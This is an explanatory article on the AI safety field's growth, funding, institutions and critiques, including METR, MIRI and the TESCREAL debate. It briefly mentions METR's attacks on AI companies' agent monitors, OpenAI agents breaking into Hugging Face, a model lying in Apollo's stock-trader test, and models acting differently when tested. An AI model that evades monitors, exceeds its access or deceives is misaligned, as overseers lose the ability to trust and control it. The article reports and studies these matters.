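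A week after announcing the split, the team described what it called a responsible scaling policy, in which a company states in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, tests for them, and promises to have certain safeguards ready before going further. By February 2025, eight companies had published roughly similar policies, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. The idea made measurement important, because the promise is meaningless unless someone can tell when a model has gained a dangerous ability. But the companies wrote the policies themselves and could change them, as Anthropic did in 2026.

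METR received its first large grant in October 2024. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the Audacious Project, which gathers donors for ambitious charities, raised about $38 million for a joint project between METR and the research institute RAND, including about $17 million for METR. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised another $71 million in six months.

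METR's work had changed by 2026, when its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. A METR employee and a Redwood employee later did the same at OpenAI. Both teams found new weaknesses. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, METR's president gave written testimony to the US Senate.

METR takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones. But it uses large amounts of free computing from the companies it examines, and needs their permission for inside access. It is also supported by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes from Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. METR's donation rule covers employees but not investors, so it doesn't remove every conflict of interest, though none of this shows that METR has softened a finding.

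### How many people work on it

McAleese made his first count in 2022, organisation by organisation. He used staff pages where he could, asked some people directly, and otherwise relied on LinkedIn and lists of who had written safety papers. He found 277 technical researchers and 86 others. The 277 included 80 people who posted on the Alignment Forum but didn't belong to any group he had listed. He thought the true total could be anywhere from 140 to 761, and rounded his estimate up to 400.

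For the 2025 count he used Google's search engine and its AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated how many staff worked on safety. His headline figures imply very fast growth:

| | 2022 | 2025 | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Policy, advocacy and other | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

The same analysis gives growth rates of 21 percent a year for technical staff and about 30 percent for other staff. These rates don't match the totals, but secondary summaries such as Longterm Wiki's include both without comment.

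The mismatch has two causes. McAleese got the lower rates by fitting a curve to the whole period from 2010 to 2025, which includes a slow first decade. He also assumed that every organisation had always been its present size. He gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2025, so his model also has 30 in 2010, when the company had only just been founded. Overcounting researchers in the early years makes growth look slower. His 2022 model, which assumed that each group grew steadily from zero, gave 28 percent a year.

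The totals, by contrast, overstate growth, because the second list is much more complete than the first. Groups that already existed in 2022 account for about 680 people in the 2025 tables, but McAleese counted only about 400 in 2022. Some of those groups had hired since, and others were missing from the first list. The field's real growth rate is somewhere between 17 and 40 percent a year. The lower figure assumes that none of those groups grew, so that the field went from 680 to about 1,090 people in three years. The higher figure assumes that the first list missed nobody.

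The totals are rough. A researcher at Russell's centre said it had about 18 full-time technical people, not the 10 in the table, and complained that Chinese groups were mostly missing. Someone at a Cambridge centre thought perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed for it worked on risks from very advanced AI. For MIRI, McAleese gives 5 advocates in 2025, whereas Longterm Wiki gives about 42 employees of all kinds. McAleese agreed with the main criticism, that he had really counted people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations.

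Nobody has published an equally detailed count for 2026. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated the safety staff at AI companies that March and concluded that they might all fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. The estimate depends heavily on which jobs count as safety.

### The money in 2026

Funding has grown much faster than staff. Coefficient Giving says that it committed $351 million to AI safety in 2025, twice as much as the year before, and that it was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* compares the main funders, using its own estimates where they haven't published a figure:

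| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

With several smaller funders included, the totals are roughly $550 million and $1.8 billion, though some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. Coefficient's share falls from about 70 percent to a little over half, so the field is becoming less dependent on one donor. Some of the estimates are guesses. The Longview figure, for example, is double the amount Longview moved in the first half of the year.

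Coefficient says it is hurrying because it thinks that AI able to transform the world may be only a few years away, and because it expects a wave of new donations, which organisations can use well only if they have already grown. It has simplified its approvals so that a typical grant needs the agreement of only one person besides its investigator. Twelve days after first talking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who wants to bring top mathematicians into AI safety, it approved $10 million for him. Karnofsky had taken a year to reach a verdict on the Singularity Institute. The faster method will fund more good projects and more bad ones, and which effect is larger depends on how soon powerful AI arrives.

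Much of the expected funding would come from shares in AI companies. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, predicted that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public (Stan 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Anthropic went public in November. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their holdings, worth $112 billion at the opening price (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Only part of this will go to AI safety, since the donors also care about causes such as global health and animal welfare. Many employees also can't sell most of their shares before spring 2027.

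Stan points out that this ties the budgets of the people who check AI companies to the value of those companies. The FTX collapse showed how quickly such money can disappear. An institute whose donors own Anthropic shares also has a reason to soften its criticism of Anthropic, even if nobody asks it to.

### MIRI turns to public warning

MIRI, the field's oldest organisation, was losing hope while the rest of the field was hiring. In 2018 it stopped publishing most of its new research because it feared the results might help people build dangerous AI sooner. At the end of 2020 it reported that the research programme it had pursued since 2017 had largely failed. Yudkowsky expressed his pessimism in public with increasing bluntness, and in March 2023 he wrote in *Time* that governments should shut down all large AI training runs and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike.

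In January 2024 MIRI officially made informing the public and changing policy its new priority, though it would continue to support some technical research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained that the staff had become "increasingly pessimistic" that anyone would solve alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to halt frontier development for a very long time. Duleba (2024) wrote in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that the aim was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier development worldwide. At the end of the year MIRI had enough money for about two more years, according to *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024).

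Some readers admired MIRI for admitting that its main work would not succeed. One of them, commenting on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), wondered whether people hired for technical knowledge and optimism about alignment would be any good at politics.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for the general public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It became a bestseller. Its main argument runs as follows:

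1. Nobody writes a modern AI's goals. Developers adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves well in training, and they don't understand the result.
2. Training for a result doesn't produce a mind that wants that result. Evolution selected people for eating food that gave them energy, and they invented sweeteners with no calories.
3. A superintelligence would therefore probably want something strange, and would get more of it by using the matter and energy that people need to live.
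4. People couldn't stop it once it was powerful enough, so they would get only one attempt.

The first step is true of current models, and there are many examples of the second. Critics mostly attack the later steps. They argue that developers, unlike evolution, can test a model, study its insides and train it again, and that a model with slightly wrong goals might still care enough about people to leave them alive. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that corrections made while an AI is weak may not last once it becomes strong, as Yudkowsky told Ben Goertzel in 2003.

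In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a treaty under which nobody could keep more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 in one place without international monitoring. Redwood, Apollo and METR assume that tests on today's models can reveal something useful about future ones. Yudkowsky and Soares think the most important test is whether alignment methods work on a superintelligence, and that nobody can run it in advance.

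## Disputes over where the field came from and what its origin did to it

As alignment research gained money and influence, people began to argue about its history. Critics point to its beginnings among the Extropians and on LessWrong to explain what it studies, what it leaves out and why outsiders shouldn't trust it. Some defenders answer that the field is older and broader than those groups, while others say its beginnings don't matter.

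### Who founded the field

Burden and colleagues divide the history into three eras. The first, until about 2000, consisted only of speculation. In the second, Yudkowsky and Bostrom began to treat AI systems as agents that maximize expected value, which let them use decision theory to reason about an AI's incentives. The community matters most in this era in their account, because online communities and research centres developed a common vocabulary. The third era began soon after *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, when neural networks were improving quickly and researchers could test more of their ideas.

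Other accounts give the field different origins. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) traces AI safety and AI ethics to technology ethics, the social study of science, and safety engineering, which studies how complex systems such as aircraft and reactors fail. But it also credits Bostrom and Yudkowsky with the ideas behind early alignment research.

*Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) describes two meanings of "safety" with separate histories. In conventional safety science, it means keeping risk acceptably low when a technology is used normally. The other meaning is preventing human extinction and similar disasters, and Wang traces it to Wiener and cybernetics. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights used the first meaning, and SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, used the second. A program that unfairly rejects female job applicants would fail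 the first standard but pass the second.

Wiener is a doubtful ancestor because, although he gave the warning first, the people on the mailing lists mostly worked out the same problems without him. Safety engineering also had little early influence. Its standards of evidence are strict. Designers of commercial aircraft, for example, aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, as Navaie (2026) notes in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. Navaie was still urging alignment researchers to learn from such fields in July 2026, which suggests that alignment research did not grow out of them.

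Machine learning has a better claim to be the field's origin, because it supplied most of the methods that alignment researchers now use. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also gave machine learning researchers questions they could study without believing in superintelligence. But half of the people who wrote that paper already knew MIRI's programme well, so even this route into the field was connected to the older community.

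In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that AI safety should include any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Many researchers would agree with this definition, but in practice they often treat work on bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think this matters because a field's boundaries affect what its members read, whom they work with and which experts governments consult. They want people to judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits, whether it addresses biased hiring programs or terrorist attacks.

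Under this definition, LessWrong is only one of several places where AI safety began. *AI safety* (2020), a count of research papers over twenty years, found that work on interpreting and explaining AI systems contributed most to the growth of technical safety research. The journal that had published the most technical papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*, which few people on SL4 would have associated with their cause.

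Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition of AI safety is a reasonable way to organise research, but it doesn't change who influenced whom. People who studied biased software in 2010 were working on AI safety by that definition, but they didn't found MIRI, name alignment or persuade Open Philanthropy to fund it. The mailing lists and LessWrong have a strong claim to have founded alignment research, but a much weaker claim to have founded AI safety as a whole.

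### The TESCREAL critique

If that claim is right, the founders' other beliefs may have shaped the field too. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres argued this in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). Torres had spent ten years in the movement the paper criticizes and had worked on AI safety.

"TESCREAL" stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism is close to Extropianism, and longtermism is the view that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Gebru and Torres treat the seven as one bundle because they share members and ideas, and trace the bundle to the twentieth-century eugenics movement.

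Eugenicists wanted to improve the human population by controlling who had children, and in the United States and elsewhere their ideas led to forced sterilization. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later, connects the two movements. Gebru and Torres also argue that the bundle inherited the eugenicists' ideas about IQ. They conclude that the old racism and contempt for disabled people remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that its members use talk of "safety" to avoid accountability for the harm their systems do.

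The field's own history provides some support for this. *Superintelligence* discusses embryo selection as one way to produce more intelligent people. In 2023 Bostrom apologised for and repudiated a racist email about intelligence that he had sent to the Extropians list in the 1990s.

Eugenics has a much weaker link to alignment research than to transhumanism. Transhumanists generally want people to choose enhancements for themselves, whereas eugenicists often wanted governments to decide who could have children. The main arguments about alignment also don't depend on any view of heredity, race or IQ. Yudkowsky, for instance, uses fifteen examples of smiles to show that training data can fit two different rules.

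The charge about "safety" talk doesn't depend on the history of eugenics either. The November 2026 statement against Anthropic, whose signers included MIRI's president, made a similar complaint about how the company used its reputation.

Torres also uses the bundle to explain why companies are building AGI at all. In an interview with Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Torres said the profit motive was at most half the explanation, and that without these ideologies people would almost certainly not be talking about AGI now. That claim goes further than the evidence about the companies' founding, which suggests the community brought AGI projects forward by perhaps a few years.

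Gebru and Torres recommend building AI for defined tasks instead of AGI. A program that only diagnoses a disease, for example, is easier to test than one meant to do everything. Karnofsky made a similar argument for tools in 2012. Yudkowsky and Soares would also be glad if nobody built AGI.

### Race in safety research

Silva and Oduro's *Whose Safety?* (November 2026) tries to measure what the field leaves out. They argue that AI safety neglects racism partly because of the roots that Gebru and Torres describe. Their evidence is 69,290 papers accepted by ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. A language model used the titles and abstracts to classify each paper as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. Silva and Oduro said beforehand what they expected to find and which results would prove them wrong.

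Safety's share of the papers grew from 0.5 percent in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, overtaking ethics. Only 11 percent of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

These last figures depend heavily on how the papers were categorized. Each paper could go into only one category. The definition of ethics included discrimination, while the definition of safety concerned misuse, misalignment and loss of control. A paper about a racist algorithm would therefore usually count as ethics, even if the algorithm was dangerous.

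The figures are also weak evidence about the field's roots, because other AI researchers rarely study race either. The study found 254 papers focused on race, 55 percent of them at three small ethics conferences. The other 114 or so were among roughly 67,600 papers at the seven mainstream conferences, or about one in 600. At that rate, about four of the 2,182 safety papers would focus on race, and the study found none. Safety research does neglect race, but most of that neglect is common to machine learning as a whole, which nobody traces to the Extropians.

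Silva and Oduro make a stronger point about companies' responsible scaling policies, most of which cover biological and other weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not discrimination. They found two exceptions, from NVIDIA and Cohere. A system that wrongly denies housing to thousands of Black applicants would therefore not trigger the safeguards in most of these policies. Other company rules or the law may deal with it, but under these policies it would not be a safety failure.

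### Does a bad origin make a bad argument?

Ozy Brennan replied to Gebru and Torres in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an article in the magazine *Asterisk*, objecting that the bundle includes people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks anyone who delays it is responsible for the deaths it could have prevented. Many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists.

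Brennan concedes that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share some unusual premises, such as that the future will soon become very strange and that AI will largely determine it. Torres emphasizes this common ground in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, an essay arguing that AI's boosters and doomsayers have the same origins. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, according to Globaia's summary, also acknowledges that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views it describes.

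The disagreement doesn't refute the critique, since two people can argue about what to do with AGI and both be wrong to expect it. But it makes the label less useful. If the same ideology leads one person to campaign for a ban on AI and another to denounce any delay, it doesn't explain much about what either does.

Brennan also argues that the real dispute is over a factual question, how likely AI is to kill everyone. Torres accuses longtermists of caring more about trillions of possible future people than about those now alive, but people can worry about AI without counting future people. If there is a 5 percent chance that AI will kill all eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 400 million. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a billion will worry more about climate change, whatever their philosophy.

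The argument then becomes about where the 5 percent comes from. Nobody can calculate it from past cases, so people rely on their own judgement or that of people they trust. Someone who has spent years on LessWrong will probably trust different people from someone who studies police use of face recognition.

The more general reply is that an argument's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher were committed eugenicists, but researchers still use statistical methods they developed, including to measure racial bias in algorithms. Wiener raised the central worry about machines and their purposes long before LessWrong existed, which is another reason not to reject it because of who took it up later.

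Even some people who dislike the community accept this reply. In September 2026, a researcher named Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and set off public alarm about AI with a Twitter thread. Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* reported that he had spent formative years in London's rationalist circles. Its writer considered the popular versions of these movements' ideas absurd and said their prominence among people who fear AI "gives me a lot of pause", but added that it would be a mistake to conclude from this that AI was fine.

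The comparison with statistics is limited because people can check Fisher's formulas without trusting him, which they can't yet do with forecasts about superintelligence. Where people have to rely on judgement, it is reasonable to ask who is judging and whether anyone outside their circle has tested their reasoning. A field's origin can also influence which questions its researchers ask, even if all their answers are correct. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports a charge of this kind from AI ethics researchers, who say that elites worry about extinction because they are unlikely to suffer from AI in any other way.

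In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), Roytburg and Miller use the term "distraction argument" for critics' related concern that work on unlikely catastrophes takes money and attention from people whom AI is already harming. That would be a good objection if the catastrophes were very unlikely, so it also depends on the disputed forecasts.

### The study of an "epistemic community"

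In 2022 Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began to study how the field produces its knowledge. Ahmed had often met people in the field as a graduate student at Berkeley and noticed how close they were. She wanted to know what Sam Bankman-Fried's money would do for a group like that. *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, published in 2024, describes AI safety as an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what counts as knowledge.

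According to Princeton CITP, the university centre where they worked, Ahmed and her colleagues examined four practices:

- **Web forums and career advice** bring people together and help them find work in the field.
- **Forecasting** produces estimates of when powerful AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be.
- **Safety research** turns the community's concerns into technical problems.
- **Prize competitions** pay people to work on questions that the community has chosen.

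They argue that these practices reinforce one another. An alarming forecast, for example, gives a donor a reason to offer a prize, and the prize brings in a student who may later write forecasts. The study opens with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and only later notices how much the community has influenced their decisions.

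In an interview for *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said that many members of the community had studied computer science, mathematics, physics or philosophy, and that they read the same few books. They posted research on forums without peer review and quickly built on one another's posts. The community also had its own charities, think tanks and polling organisations. She told Hendrix that some of the FTX Future Fund's grants had paid for professors to take time off from teaching, and that the professors had thought of the money as an ordinary grant and had not looked into the ideas behind it.

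Much of this would describe any successful new field. Economists also read the same books, recommend one another's students and advise governments. Ahmed and her colleagues chose to describe one community in depth rather than compare it with similar ones, so their study can't show whether AI safety is unusually closed.

Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and looked at who had written papers with whom. They found that 83 percent of collaborations stayed within one group or the other. Their figures for each group imply that out of 100 collaborations, about 47 were between safety researchers, 36 were between ethics researchers and 17 were between the two groups. If the same people had paired up at random, about half of the collaborations would have been between the two groups.

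So safety researchers do keep to themselves, but the people who study AI's present harms do so almost as much. The comparison covers only conference papers, though, which is a large gap. It omits people who publish only on LessWrong, and they may be the most isolated of all. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed safety research, has the same gap and acknowledges that the forums are central to parts of the field.

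### Speed and peer review

Some AI safety researchers interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) made the same complaint, listing "being too insular" among the community's mistakes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes researchers in the San Francisco area who share funders, offices and houses, and sometimes date one another. The article discloses that Transformer, an AI news site, shares its main funder, Coefficient Giving, with much of the field.

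The article gives examples of how this can affect research. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of how models work inside, ignore earlier work and so reinvent existing methods. Other researchers compared studies of "scheming" AI with the ape language research of fifty years ago, in which scientists who hoped to find language in apes read too much into the animals' behavior. They pointed out that most of the papers on scheming came from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected dangerous AI.

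This is a reason to check those papers carefully, but it doesn't show that their results are wrong. Anyone with access to the model could have repeated Apollo's test with the imaginary stock trader, for instance. Bias is a bigger danger in deciding what a lie in an invented scenario implies about the model's behaviour elsewhere.

The field's defenders say that it had to build its own institutions. Universities showed little interest for a long time, and a young researcher who wanted a department's approval in 2005 might have waited ten years for it. Burden and colleagues recount that Martin Rees, an eminent astronomer who wrote a book about threats to humanity, placed Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond "the visionary fringe" and compared the singularity to the Rapture. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had considered alignment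 "very fringe".

Peer review is also slow. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time when companies keep releasing new models. The reviews aren't always good either, since some overworked reviewers have handed the job to ChatGPT. Machine learning researchers of all kinds now post papers online before peer review. On LessWrong, a critic can respond the same day and everyone can read the exchange, as they could when Karnofsky criticized the Singularity Institute.

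This is a good defence of publishing quickly, but a weaker one of staying apart. Universities have become much more interested in safety and no longer lack students who want to work on it. In 2023 Krueger listed three reasons that researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual places. They already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it. Only the last has much to do with speed, and the first is almost exactly what the critics complain about.

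Open debate also has limits on a site whose readers share many assumptions. An expert who thinks the subject is silly probably won't answer a post on LessWrong. The Alignment Forum's moderators say that people who work on alignment professionally still have to win the trust of existing members before they can join.

Navaie cares more about whether anyone else checks researchers' results than about where they publish. Most AI researchers try to show that a system can do something, and a few failures don't matter much. Alignment researchers need to show that a system won't do something, even when people try to provoke it and even if it behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Navaie argues that this needs stronger evidence than an ordinary benchmark score.

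The proposal has eight principles, including independent verification and a clear account of what remains uncertain. Journals, funders and companies would score research against them. Four levels of disclosure would let outsiders check results too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish in full. Navaie doesn't claim that following the code would prove an AI safe, and he recognises that whoever adopts it first may fall behind competitors who don't.

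Navaie tried part of the idea on ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, and four reported worst-case results or tests under attack. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside team's attempt to break its main claim. The sample is tiny, and he scored every paper himself. Even if a quarter of alignment papers had such checks, a random sample of ten would include no such papers about 6 percent of the time. He also didn't score ordinary AI papers for comparison, so the lack of checking may be a habit that alignment researchers picked up from machine learning.

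Peer review alone wouldn't fix this, because reviewers usually read a paper without repeating the experiments. Replication doesn't have to delay publication, since researchers can post a result at once and pay another team to repeat the work afterwards. Some outside testing already happens. In 2026, for example, METR tested Anthropic's monitoring systems by attacking them. METR is independent of Anthropic but grew out of the same community, so its staff may share some of the assumptions that most need checking.
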